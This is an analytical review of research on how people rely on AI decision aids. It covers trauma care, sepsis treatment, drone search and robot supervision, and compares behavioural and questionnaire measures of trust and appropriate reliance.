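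## Early advice or better advice: trauma care and drone search

Information arrives gradually in an emergency, so an aid that makes its recommendation early has less information to use and will be wrong more often. An aid that waits may give better advice, but people may have already decided by then.

Suppose that doctors decide correctly 60% of the time on their own, and that they follow any advice that arrives before they decide. Advice that is right 75% of the time and arrives before every decision adds 15 correct decisions in every 100. Advice that is right 90% of the time but arrives after 60 of the 100 decisions can improve only the other 40, so it adds 12. The later aid would also have a lower compliance rate, even though doctors trust both aids equally.

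### A decision aid for injured children

Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, tested an aid for trauma resuscitation, the emergency treatment of badly injured patients when they reach hospital. They recruited 34 doctors and a nurse practitioner from six US health systems. Twenty worked in surgery, ten in emergency medicine and five in critical care.

Participants worked alone and online through 12 simulated cases, which the researchers based on real children and chose because the right treatment was hard to judge. In each case a voice read out the paramedics' report and the findings of the examination, which took 91 seconds on average. Participants had until 30 seconds after the voice stopped to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether the child needed neurosurgery. They received one of three kinds of support:

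- no support, in three cases;
- a summary, in three cases, on a display that collected the findings as the voice reported them and highlighted abnormal ones;
- a summary and a recommendation, in six cases, with advice on both treatments appearing when the voice stopped.

The researchers simulated the aid and made 9 of its 12 recommendations correct. They told participants that it could make mistakes, but not how often. One participant had trouble with the videos, so the analysis covers 816 decisions by the other 34.

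| Comparison | Odds ratio for a correct decision | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Summary against no support | 1.26 | 0.79 to 1.98 |
| Summary and recommendation against no support | 1.80 | 1.21 to 2.70 |
| Summary and recommendation against summary alone | 1.44 | 0.96 to 2.14 |

Only the second difference was significant. Participants were right about 56% of the time without support and roughly two thirds of the time with a summary and a recommendation. Neither kind of support changed how long they took to decide.

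The recommendations themselves may have helped little, because many came too late. In about half of all decisions, participants chose their first answer after hearing the vital signs but before hearing the examination results. The next table shows what happened to the 408 recommendations the researchers had prepared.

| | Correct recommendation | Wrong recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Participant finished the case before it appeared | 103 | 31 |
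| Final answer agreed with it | 132 | 34 |
| Final answer disagreed with it | 69 | 36 |
| Participant ran out of time | 2 | 1 |
| Total | 306 | 102 |

Participants' final answers matched 166 of the recommendations they saw. In 114 of those cases, they had already chosen the same answer before seeing the recommendation, so measuring compliance from final answers alone would greatly overstate it.

Participants switched answers in 15 of the 66 cases where a correct recommendation contradicted their wrong answer, compared with only 2 of the 31 where a wrong recommendation contradicted their right one. The advice therefore corrected some mistakes and caused few, but participants usually kept a wrong answer even when the advice was correct.

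So few switches cannot explain most of the improvement. Participants settled on some answers before the voice stopped, when the two displays were still identical. Of these answers, 64% were right in the cases with recommendations and 55% in the cases with a summary alone. Chance may explain some of this gap, and so may easier cases, because these percentages, unlike the main comparison, are not adjusted for differences between cases. Mastrianni and colleagues also found no significant difference in accuracy between decisions with correct recommendations and decisions with wrong ones. If the recommendations had caused most of the improvement, decisions with correct ones would probably have been more accurate.

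### Ignoring the aid, and being seen to ignore it

Afterwards, 18 participants said they had considered the recommendations and 12 said they had ignored them. Several of the 12 thought the advice was too crude for decisions that depend on many factors. Others did not trust it because it could be wrong and they knew nothing about how the system had learned. One surgeon said that knowing how colleagues had trained was a reason to trust them, and that he or she had no such reason to trust the AI.

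This is distrust in the ordinary sense, but the researchers had withheld information that might have reduced it. The 12 had no way of knowing that following every recommendation would have made them right 75% of the time, well above what participants managed unaided on these difficult cases.

Participants also worried that openly departing from such an aid's advice in a real resuscitation might make teammates distrust them or lead to legal trouble. Doctors whom the researchers had interviewed while designing the display raised the legal worry too, especially if the hospital stored the recommendations in patients' records. One junior surgeon expected to be more afraid of contradicting the AI in real time, assuming that its training reflected the best standard of care. Another thought contradicting it would be hard but possible, since doctors already disagree with test results.

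The experiment could not test these fears, because everyone decided alone and anonymously. If they are justified, showing the recommendation on a screen that the whole team can see would give people more to lose by overriding it, especially the most junior person in the room. People would then comply more often without trusting the recommendations more. Mastrianni and colleagues want hospitals to settle in advance, for each role in the team, who is responsible when a doctor departs from the advice.

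### Accepting part of a recommendation

The 24 intensive-care clinicians in *Ignore, Trust, or Negotiate* (Sivaraman, Bukowski and colleagues, 2023) could respond more freely than the doctors in the trauma study, who could only answer yes or no. The aid recommended doses of intravenous fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure for patients with sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Each clinician thought aloud while choosing treatments for four real patients from past hospital records, and saw the aid's advice for three of them.

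Seven clinicians ignored the advice throughout. Three either accepted or dismissed each recommendation as a whole, and two always followed at least part of it. The other 12 did what the researchers call negotiating, such as giving the fluid but not the drug, changing the dose, or delaying part of the treatment. One did not object to the drug but would have tried fluids first and added the drug within a couple of hours if they failed. A record of only the first decision would show the drug as rejected, though the clinician might have given it later.

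Agreement with the aid was again a poor measure of its influence. Clinicians chose the same combination of treatments as the aid in about 42% of cases when they saw its advice and in 33% when they did not.

Urgency seemed to make the clinicians who negotiated less flexible. They accepted advice that contradicted their own plan more readily when the patient looked stable than when the patient was getting worse. But Sivaraman and colleagues set no time limit, and they chose cases in which the aid differed from what most clinicians had done. Their result therefore concerns how serious the case seemed, and it provides little evidence about how clinicians respond when they have only seconds to answer.

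### Instant and delayed advice in a drone search

In *The Timing Dependencies of Trust*, Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2026) directly compared early advice with better advice. Seventeen people wore virtual-reality headsets and watched a dim landscape from a drone's viewpoint. Whenever an object came into view, a marker appeared over it for 2.5 seconds. Before the marker vanished, they had to press one button if the object was a target or another if it was harmless. The marker turned red if the aid classified the object as a target and blue if it did not.

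| | Instant advice | Delayed advice |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the colour appeared | None | About 0.9 to 1.6 s |
| Accuracy of the advice | 78% | 90% |
| Participants correct when the advice was right | 87.1% | 90.3% |
| Participants correct when the advice was wrong | 50.2% | 61.1% |
| Participants correct overall (calculated) | About 79% | About 87% |

Baker and colleagues do not report compliance separately. With only two buttons, however, anyone who gives a wrong answer after wrong advice has done what the aid recommended. Compliance with wrong advice was therefore at most 49.8% when it was instant and 38.9% when it was delayed. (The true rates may be lower, because missed responses may count as errors.)

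Baker and colleagues conclude that instant advice led to "blind compliance", while the delay let people form their own view first and then feel a conflict if the aid disagreed. That may be right, but the experiment can't establish it because the slower aid was also more accurate. Some participants may also have pressed a button before the delayed colour appeared, which would mean they weren't resisting the aid's advice. The paper gives no average response times, so readers can't tell how often this happened.

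Each participant also saw few wrong recommendations. With 150 objects per aid, the instant aid would have been wrong about 33 times and the delayed one about 15 times. *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception* (Baker, Hinton and colleagues, 2025) reports a similar task with instant advice only, in which people in dim light were right 43.5% of the time when the advice was wrong. That is almost seven points below the 50.2% in the later paper, so the 11-point gap between the two aids is less impressive than it looks. The later paper also describes its experiment inconsistently, saying in one place that the light stays dim throughout and in another that the blocks alternate between low and high workload.

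Participants gained little from combining what they saw with the aid's advice. They did about as well as the instant aid would have done alone, and slightly worse than the delayed aid would have. They still gave about eight more correct answers per 100 objects with the delayed aid than with the instant one. If a correct answer is worth 100 points and everyone waits for the advice, a delay averaging 1.25 seconds is worth accepting as long as each second of waiting loses less than about 7 points. The loss could be far greater for pilots with a few seconds to avoid a collision.

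The researchers also recorded electrical activity from participants' scalps and trained a program to guess from it whether a person was looking at a target. They reasoned that the brain may register a target even when the person presses the wrong button. They then combined participants' answers into simulated teams. When the instant advice was wrong, teams of eight were right 74.2% of the time using button presses and response times, and 81.8% when the program's guesses were added. With delayed advice, teams of eight were always right without the program, but it helped teams of four. Team members never spoke to one another, and all the teams came from the same 17 people, so the results cannot show how a real team would handle bad advice.

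### Paying people to decide for themselves

Reliance can also change a great deal while the aid stays the same. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, asked 180 people to identify the objects in up to 30 distorted photographs within five minutes. Participants saw the AI's answer and its confidence, then chose whether to accept the answer or solve the image themselves.

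The researchers explain the choice with a short formula. A person who wants the highest payoff should accept the advice when

chance that the AI is right ≥ own chance of being right − effort ÷ (reward + penalty)

Suppose a right answer earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 10, and the effort of working out the answer is equivalent to losing 2 points. Someone who would be right 80% of the time alone should then accept advice that is at least 70% likely to be right. A countdown increases the effort penalty, because time spent on one image is lost to the others. If the penalty rises to 4 points, the same person should accept advice that is only 60% likely to be right, even though their opinion of the AI has not changed.

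With effort back at 2 points, a bonus of 5 for each image solved correctly alone instead raises the threshold from 70% to 90%. Holstein and colleagues tested this by giving three groups of 60 the same images and advice but different payment schemes, each with a maximum of £1.80.

| | No bonus | Bonus on every image | Bonus only when the AI was less confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay for a correct answer | 6p | 3p | 3p |
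| Extra pay for a correct answer reached alone | None | 3p | 6p |
| AI answers accepted | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Accuracy | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Images completed | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The acceptance figures probably exaggerate the effect, because the researchers gave more weight to people whose choices varied little, including those who almost never accepted the advice. Averaging the paper's results equally across three kinds of image gives 48%, 21% and 33%. The drop is still large, and distrust can't explain it.

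The differences in accuracy are much less convincing. The researchers call them significant, but each is only about a tenth of a standard deviation, and an ordinary comparison of two groups of 60 would be very unlikely to detect a difference that small.

Some participants also only appeared to work independently. They could choose to solve an image, enter the answer the AI had just shown them and collect the bonus. The rate of choosing to solve an image and then giving the AI's answer was 17.3% without a bonus and 45.4% with a bonus on every image. Some of these people had reached the same answer on their own, but others admitted that they did it for the money. In a log, they would appear to have overridden the aid even though they gave the answer it recommended.

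### What time pressure changes

Time pressure seems to make people keep the first answer they see or form. Mastrianni and colleagues contrast two experiments in their review of earlier work. Rastogi and colleagues showed people an AI's prediction at the start of a task, and those with less time departed less from wrong predictions. Cao and colleagues showed the AI's advice after people had given their own answer, and those with less time were less likely to change it. If so, a short deadline would raise compliance with early advice and lower compliance with late advice, even if people trusted both equally.

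Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, found the first half of this pattern among experts. They asked 28 people trained in pathology to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, after a two-week break, with an AI's estimate on the screen. Participants' final answers depended slightly more on their own first estimates than on the AI's, even when a time limit increased the AI's influence. Wrong advice did not overturn correct judgements more often under the time limit, but the resulting errors were larger. More experienced participants relied on the AI less.

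*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports two experiments in which people chose medicines for imaginary aliens by working through logical rules. They saw the AI's advice either before or after giving their own answer. In the second experiment, with 316 people, time pressure made participants copy more of the AI's poor recommendations when the advice came first. Participants also answered faster with early advice than with late advice, at similar accuracy. In the first experiment, with 159 people, the corresponding rise in copying, from 51% to 56%, was not significant.

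The difference between the two may come from habit. In the first experiment, everyone worked both with and without a timer, and people who had already worked with the timer kept up the faster pace after it was removed. People in that experiment also copied poor *late* advice slightly more often under time pressure, with the rate rising from 37% to 42%. If people were clinging to their first answer, the rate should have fallen. Swaroop and colleagues describe Cao's results as more mixed than Mastrianni and colleagues do, with the direction of the effect depending on the task and on when the pressure began.

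People don't read advice that arrives after they have finished, as a third of the trauma recommendations did, or that comes faster than they can deal with it, as may have happened with some of the ignored messages in the rescue games. A deadline can therefore raise compliance among people who see the advice while reducing the number who see it. Rosbach and colleagues note that earlier studies disagree about whether time pressure increases or reduces reliance. Some of that disagreement may come from counting advice that people had no time to read as rejected.

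## Questionnaires compared with behaviour as measures of trust

Researchers often can't tell from a log of decisions whether people rejected advice or had no time to read it. They can instead ask people how much they trust the aid, but a questionnaire given during a task interrupts it, and one given afterwards relies on memory. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021), which reviewed both behavioural and self-report measures, found that researchers most often used questions they had written themselves, typically a single one, instead of an established scale.

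Behaviour avoids both problems, but workload, perceived risk and self-confidence can change it without changing trust.

### Nine behavioural measures

The review lists nine behavioural measures. The table's last column combines the review's cautions with other possible causes of the behaviour, such as a rule that requires people to comply.

| Measure | Usual interpretation | What else could produce it |
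|---|---|---|
| Following recommendations or alarms | Trust | Heavy workload, a rule, or having already chosen the same thing |
| Leaving automation to run | Trust greater than self-confidence | Being too busy to step in |
| Handing over a task one could do oneself | Strong trust | A demanding task, or a long wait to do it oneself |
| Taking back control | Distrust | Spare time, or confidence in one's own skill |
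| Checking the aid's work | Distrust | Boredom, high stakes, or a check that costs little |
| Deciding quickly about advice | Trust | A deadline or an easy case |
| Reacting slowly to an event the automation should handle | Overtrust | Distraction or tiredness |
| Investing money in the aid in an economic game | Trust | A taste for gambling |
| Scoring well together with a reliable aid | Trust | The person's own skill |

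Researchers interpret response speed in opposite ways. They take a quick decision about advice as a sign of trust, but a slow reaction to an alarm as a sign of overtrust, because the person may have stopped watching. Kohn and colleagues describe the evidence on reaction times as mixed.

They consider handing over a task or investing money a stronger sign of trust than leaving automation to run, because the person actively accepts a risk. They still recommend pairing any behavioural measure with self-report and checking that the two are related. Their list does not include movement synchrony or muting an AI, but the same advice applies to both.

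### Whether the advice was right

None of these measures directly records whether a person followed the right advice. To see what recording this would add, suppose an operator chooses between two robots 100 times, and only one robot can do the job each time. The operator makes a first choice, sees the aid's recommendation and then makes a final choice.

| First choice | Advice | Final choice follows advice | Final choice goes against advice |
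|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong | Right | 18 | 12 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 8 | 0 |
| Right | Wrong | 3 | 9 |

The operator followed the recommendation 79 times, but in 58 of those cases had already chosen the recommended robot. The advice could change the choice only in the 42 cases where the operator had first chosen a different robot, and the operator switched in half of them.

Two rates describe how well the operator handled those 42 cases:

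- Rightly following: when the first choice was wrong and the advice was right, the operator switched in 18 of 30 cases, or 60%.
- Rightly overriding: when the first choice was right and the advice was wrong, the operator kept it in 9 of 12 cases, or 75%.

Researchers call these relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 10 reported the first and 9 the second. Sixteen reported final accuracy, which is less informative. Here it rises from 62% to 77%, but that figure doesn't show that the operator also missed 12 chances to correct a mistake.

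Terms such as "over-reliance" also have several definitions, which can give different rates for the same choices. The operator accepted 11 of the 20 wrong recommendations, a rate of 55%. Excluding the eight cases in which the operator had already made the same mistake leaves 3 of 12, or 25%. Another formula in the review divides the same three cases by all 42 disagreements, which gives 7%. These differences support Raees and Papangelis's argument for common definitions.

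### Sensitivity and bias

Signal detection theory, a method for studying how people tell a signal from noise, separates two things that affect compliance. Sensitivity (d′) is how well a person tells right advice from wrong. Bias (c) is how ready they are to accept advice, whether right or wrong. A negative value means they lean towards accepting it.

Both come from two rates. The hit rate is the share of right advice that the person accepts, here 68 of 80, or 85%. The false-alarm rate is the share of wrong advice that they accept, here 55%. The standard formulas are:

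d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × (z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate))

The function z converts a percentage into standard deviations on a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The operator's rates become 1.04 and 0.13, which gives a d′ of 0.91 and a c of −0.58.

A lean towards acceptance can be sensible. If accepting wrong advice and rejecting right advice are equally costly, the best bias is:

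best c = −ln(odds that the advice is right) ÷ d′

The aid is right 80 times in 100, so the odds that it is right are 4 to 1 and the best c is about −1.5. The operator leans towards the aid, but not nearly far enough. With the best bias and the same sensitivity, the operator would be right about 81 times in 100 instead of 77.

In *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft (2024) applied these measures to 131 students. Each student had up to 25 seconds to choose between two uncrewed vehicles in each of 200 missions, with an aid that was right 75% of the time. A fuller display of the aid's reasoning raised the hit rate, the share of right advice that participants accepted, from about 86% to 91%. Participants rejected 72% of wrong advice with the simpler display and 73% with the fuller one. Sensitivity rose from 1.81 to 2.15, which means they told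 right advice from wrong better. Bias moved from −0.25 to −0.39, which means they also became readier to accept advice of either kind. Average trust on a questionnaire rose slightly, from 2.41 to 2.60 out of 5.

About half the participants also saw a confidence rating for the aid's advice. Advice labelled "highly confident" was right 90% of the time, and advice labelled "somewhat confident" was right 60% of the time.

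| | Somewhat confident | Highly confident |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 74% | 64% |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Best bias (calculated) | −0.22 | −1.22 |

Participants caught fewer errors when the aid was highly confident, even though their bias was too cautious for that advice and about right for the less confident advice. The missed errors therefore don't necessarily show overreliance. This calculation of bias is rough because it uses group averages and assumes that both kinds of mistake are equally serious.

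Behavioural measures also depend on how researchers score missing answers. Tatasciore and colleagues scored them as wrong, so a participant who ran out of time was counted as failing to accept the advice when it was right, and as failing to reject it when it was wrong. This probably mattered little in their experiment, where correct decisions took about 11 seconds on average. In a busier task, the same scoring could make a slow person look both too sceptical and too trusting.

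Behavioural measures of trust are also affected by the operator's preferences. Suppose an operator rightly followed the aid's recommendation to switch robots in 18 of 30 cases and wrongly refused in the other 12. In 6 of those 12, the recommended robot was 40 metres further away and the operator didn't think the trip was worthwhile. Excluding those 6 cases raises the rate of rightly following from 60% to 75%, even though the operator's opinion of the aid is the same.

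### A trust questionnaire against a first choice

In *Comparing Psychometric and Behavioral Predictors of Compliance During Human-AI Interactions*, Gurney, Pynadath and Wang (2023) used data from three previous experiments to compare how well a questionnaire and early behaviour predicted compliance. A simulated robot entered buildings ahead of the participant and recommended whether to put on protective gear. Putting on the gear took a little time, but meeting a threat without it brought a large time penalty.

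Participants had first completed the Disposition to Trust Inventory, a set of 12 statements that other researchers developed to study online shopping. The statements are about people in general (for example, that most keep their promises) and don't mention robots.

| | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants analysed | 198 online workers | 49 military cadets | 148 online workers |
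| Buildings searched | 24 | 120 | 45 |
| Change in later compliance for each extra point on the questionnaire | +0.7 (p = 0.36) | +0.4 (p = 0.74) | −5.2 (p = 0.003) |
| Change in later compliance if the person followed the first recommendation | +8.6 (p = 0.001) | +4.3 (p = 0.017) | +11.5 (p < 0.001) |
| Variation explained by the experimental conditions alone | 42.0% | 4.7% | 4.0% |
| With the questionnaire added | 42.2% | 5.0% | 9.6% |
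| With the first choice added | 45.2% | 16.3% | 12.5% |

(Changes are in percentage points.)

In all three studies, a single choice predicted later compliance better than a 12-item questionnaire did. In Study 3, people who scored higher on the questionnaire complied less. The questionnaire did not predict the first choice in any of the studies.

The first choice was still a modest predictor, adding 3 to 12 percentage points to the variation explained. In Study 3, the choice just after the robot's first mistake was a better predictor, raising the variation explained from 3.7% to 22%. Observing more behaviour did not always help, since the cadets' compliance over the whole first mission of 15 buildings did not predict their compliance in the other seven missions (p = 0.82).

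Gurney and colleagues suggest that early behaviour may reflect a person's predisposition to trust more accurately than the questionnaire, provided that compliance depends on trust. Their data can't establish this, because stable habits of any kind would make early compliance predict later compliance. For example, a participant who hates the delay of putting on the gear may refuse it at the first building and at many later ones, however much they trust the robot.

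The failure of this questionnaire is also weak evidence about questionnaires on the aid itself, because someone can think well of most people and have no opinion about a robot's chemical sensors.

### Seventeen aviators and four tasks at once

For *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025), a US Army laboratory asked 17 military aviators about automation and had them handle four simulated cockpit tasks at once, in four trials of about five minutes each. The aviators could hand any task to automation, which was 70% accurate in two trials and 90% in the other two. The automation carried out the tasks itself, so it was not strictly a decision aid.

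The aviators rated their general tendency to trust automation before the trials (trait trust) and their trust in this system after each trial (state trust). The researchers recorded whether the aviators switched the automation on unprompted, whether they switched it on after a prompt, and how long it stayed on.

People with higher trait trust also reported higher state trust (p = 0.047), but neither rating predicted time spent using automation (p-values above 0.48), switching it on unprompted (p = 0.74 and 0.99) or responding to a prompt (p = 0.72 and 0.39). The aviators also used the automation about equally at both levels of accuracy.

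The type of task made a much larger difference. Aviators switched on the automation unprompted in 87% of cases for managing fuel and other resources and in 75% for tracking a target, compared with 37% for communications and 35% for monitoring systems. They were also more likely to follow a prompt when they felt busier. Their workload ratings averaged 20.8 when they followed a prompt and 15.9 when they didn't.

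Ranes and colleagues call this a gap between belief and behaviour. A measure is hard to treat as a general level of trust when it shows the same aviator trusting automation with fuel but not with radio calls. But 17 people are too few to rule out a real relationship between trait trust and automation use. Even if the correlation in this sample were exactly zero, the 95% confidence interval would run from about −0.48 to 0.48.

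The questionnaire could also be part of the problem. The aviators rated state trust on a 12-item checklist. Kohn and colleagues describe it as the most widely used published scale, but cite evidence that it is less sensitive than some alternatives and tends to produce favourable ratings. The published results don't compare ratings at 70% and 90% accuracy, so it is unclear whether the aviators noticed the difference.

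The aviators also scored higher when they used the automation more, whatever they thought of it. Each additional 10% of the time with automation on was associated with a 1.06-point rise in the task score. A busy person can sensibly hand a task to a system they distrust if they would otherwise neglect the task.

### A running trust score

Ratings given after a trial may miss changes during it. Hartzler and colleagues therefore had their 28 drone supervisors keep a trust score from 1 to 5 on the screen and update it with a key press whenever their trust changed. The researchers then compared the latest score with how the supervisor responded to each set of recommended flight paths.

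Participants checked 81.1% of the 841 sets before deciding. They rejected 96 unread and accepted only 23 unread. The researchers took unread acceptance as high trust, checking as moderately low trust and unread rejection as very low trust.

Participants accepted advice without reading it more often when their trust score was higher. The overall relationship between scores and responses was significant (p < 0.001) but fairly weak. Hartzler and colleagues report an effect size of 0.262, where 0.1 is conventionally small and 0.3 medium, though calculating it from their test result gives about 0.24.

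Even this figure needs caution, because the test treated 749 responses from 28 people as if each came from a different person and split the 23 unread acceptances across five levels of trust. It also left out the 4.4% of sets that participants ignored, because the data did not show when an ignored recommendation had occurred. Participants often neglected to update the trust score until a researcher reminded them, so some scores were probably out of date.

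Participants in this task may also have rejected recommendations unread for a reason other than distrust. The system calculated each path from the drone's position at the time of the recommendation and did not update the path as the drone moved. Accepting an old recommendation would send the drone back to where it had been before it could start on the new path. Participants therefore had more reason to dismiss a recommendation unread the longer it had waited.

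The running score is still a useful advance because it measures the attitude before the response and separately from it. Participants also gave higher scores in the first three minutes of a mission when the recommendations were good (2.98) than when they were poor (2.66), so the score reflected the quality of the advice to some extent.

### Estimating trust from behaviour

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) provides the best evidence here that behaviour and self-report can agree. The study analysed data from 33 students who watched a simulated robot pick objects off shelves. The students could let the robot try or take over with a joystick, and the robot sometimes asked for help.

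A success by the robot earned 3 points, a failure lost 4 and taking over earned nothing, so letting the robot try was worthwhile if its chance of success was above 4 in 7, or 57%. Its actual chance of success was 97% for easy objects and 75% for objects behind obstacles.

The researchers fitted a hidden Markov model, which assumes that each person moves between two unseen states as events unfold. They called these states high and low trust. They trained the model on what the robot did, how hard the object was to reach, whether the robot succeeded and what the person did.

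The model estimated that people would let the robot try difficult objects 94% of the time in the high state and 43% in the low state. For easy objects, the figures were 100% and 97%, so watching someone supervise an easy task reveals almost nothing about their state.

The students also rated their trust from 0 to 10 each time the robot finished a shelf. The model never saw these ratings, but its median estimate of the chance of high trust rose with them. Mangalindan and colleagues fitted this curve, in which r is the rating:

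chance of high trust = 0.885 ÷ (1 + exp(−1.184 × (r − 2.932)))

| Rating | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Estimated chance of high trust | 46% | 69% | 81% | 86% | 88% | 88% |

The curve is almost flat above 6, so behaviour barely distinguishes someone who rates their trust at 6 from someone who rates it at 10. Nobody gave a rating below 3. The researchers also fitted the curve to medians, which hides how widely the estimates varied, especially for middling ratings.

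The agreement between the model's estimates and the person's ratings may come partly from the robot's record rather than the person's behaviour. A failure lowers the model's estimate, and it probably lowers the person's rating too. A simple count of recent failures might therefore have matched the ratings just as well. The researchers could test this by comparing their model with one that uses the robot's record but not the person's choices.

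In a second experiment, with data from 18 people, the robot used the estimate to decide when to ask for help with difficult objects. It asked when the estimated chance of high trust was 0.73 or less. The median score was 84, compared with 69 for a robot that ignored trust (p = 0.0007). Average trust on a questionnaire was also higher, at 50.7 against 44.9 (p = 0.034). However, the robot that ignored trust never asked for help, so a fairer comparison would be a robot that asked equally often but at random.

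This task differs from the aviators' in ways that could explain the conflicting results. It had one robot, no choice of teammate and no travel distance to consider, and the model accounted for difficulty. The remaining influence on behaviour was mostly the person's belief about whether the robot would succeed. The aviators had four tasks competing for their attention, and the demands of each task strongly influenced when they used automation. Under the choice rule, behaviour is a good guide to trust only when the other terms stay fixed or have been measured.

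### The circularity objection

Suppose researchers define trust as the share of an aid's advice that people follow. They raise the aid's accuracy from 70% to 90%, and that share rises from 60% to 80%. They can conclude that people follow a more accurate aid more often, but not that higher trust caused the increase, because they have defined trust as the share of advice followed. To test whether trust explains the change, they need a measure of trust that can vary independently of how often people follow the advice.

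Benk and Sokol show that researchers commonly measure trust calibration and appropriate reliance in much the same way, for example by counting how often people agree with an AI, even though the two concepts are different. A typical experiment changes how trustworthy the aid is and then measures how much people rely on it. If participants rely on it more when it is more trustworthy, the researchers call their trust calibrated, although they may never have measured trust as an attitude.

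If people's first choices predict their later ones, an aid can reasonably use them to judge which people need longer explanations, whether or not the cause is trust. But designers can't learn from that prediction alone how to change what people do. If people override an aid because the recommended robot is far away, a better explanation of its sensors won't help.

As a second solution, Raees and Papangelis propose studying appropriate reliance directly and keeping it separate from trust. The two rates for the 42 disagreements measure appropriate reliance without requiring any claim about people's attitudes. But someone has to decide which final choice was right. That is easy when only one robot can do the job, but harder in the Michigan search mission, where the right choice depended on each person's goals.

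Benk and Sokol's doubts about calibration when goals are unsettled also apply here. They consider a reply based on work by Ziyang Guo and colleagues, who compare people's decisions with those of an ideal decision-maker whose goals are known. Benk and Sokol answer that this comparison works only once the goals are settled. Their objection is weak against a game with fixed scoring, but much stronger against an experiment that penalises people for caring about something the score leaves out.

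They don't claim that trust is irrelevant, and they admit that it is difficult to judge a decision by its process instead of its result. If the hiker in their example ends up with a head injury, most people would find it absurd to call the hiker's choice successful, even if the reasoning was sound.

A third reply is to treat trust as a hidden cause and look for several independent signs of it. Hartzler and colleagues compared behaviour with a separate score, and Mangalindan and colleagues checked their estimate against ratings that the model had not used. Neither comparison is circular, but a correlation between a rating and a behaviour can't show that one caused the other, because a run of bad advice could have changed both. To show causation, researchers have to change trust while keeping everything else that affects the choice the same.

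### A design that could separate trust from preference

A suitable experiment could use the choice between two robots, with an aid that recommends one of them each round. Researchers would vary three things independently:

- Reliability: the aid is right 70% of the time in some blocks of rounds and 90% in others.
- Travel distance: the recommended robot is 0, 10, 20 or 40 metres further away than the other.
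- Teammate identity: the aid recommends the person's favourite robot in half the rounds and the other robot in the rest.

These make 16 combinations. Ten rounds of each would take 40 minutes at 15 seconds a round. Reliability has to change in blocks because people need time to notice the change, while distance and identity can change every round. The researchers would tell participants that the aid's advice doesn't take distance into account.

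Researchers could create a favourite by having each participant practise with one robot picked at random. The practice could also make that robot seem more competent, so the researchers should tell participants that both robots perform equally well and ask how likely each is to succeed.

The advice would appear only when the participant opened it, which would show who had seen it and when. The researchers would treat opening the advice as a separate result, since either a heavy workload or low trust could stop people from doing so. Participants would also make a first choice before the advice became available. Asking for a first choice could itself affect the final one, so the researchers should ask for it in only half the rounds and compare the final choices with those in the other half.

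The next step is to estimate how much each factor counts. Before the advice, the pull towards robot A can be written as:

pull before advice = −(k × extra metres to A) + (m × favourite)

After the advice, it becomes:

pull after advice = pull before advice + (t × recommendation)

"Favourite" is +1 if the person prefers A and −1 if they prefer B, and "recommendation" is +1 or −1 in the same way. A standard logistic formula turns the pull into a chance of choosing A:

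chance of choosing A = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−pull))

Researchers can estimate k and m, the weights of distance and liking, from first choices, and then estimate t, the weight of the advice, from final choices. Suppose they find k = 0.05 and m = 0.4, with t = 1.0 for the 90% aid and 0.4 for the 70% aid. The table shows the chance that the person chooses A when the aid recommends it.

| Situation | Before advice | After advice from the 70% aid | After advice from the 90% aid |
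|---|---|---|---|
| A is 30 m further away, B is the favourite | 13% | 18% | 29% |
| A is 30 m further away, A is the favourite | 25% | 33% | 48% |
| Equal distance, B is the favourite | 40% | 50% | 65% |

In the first situation, advice from the 90% aid more than doubles the chance that the person chooses A, although the person still overrides the aid 71% of the time. A simple count of compliance would miss this effect and suggest deep distrust. Dividing t by k gives the influence of the advice in metres, which is 20 for the 90% aid and 8 for the 70% aid. Liking also has an influence of 8 metres.

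People may defer to an aid out of habit or a sense of duty, so the weight they give its advice is not the same as trust. To test whether trust leads people to follow advice, the researchers could show a random half of the participants the aid's true record before they start and ask everyone to rate their trust at intervals. If the record raised both the ratings and t but left k and m unchanged, that would be good evidence that it does. If t rose but the ratings did not, another cause, such as deference to an official record, would be more likely.

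For a team, the researchers would fit the weights to each member's private choices. Otherwise, a captain who dislikes long trips could make three people appear to distrust the aid.
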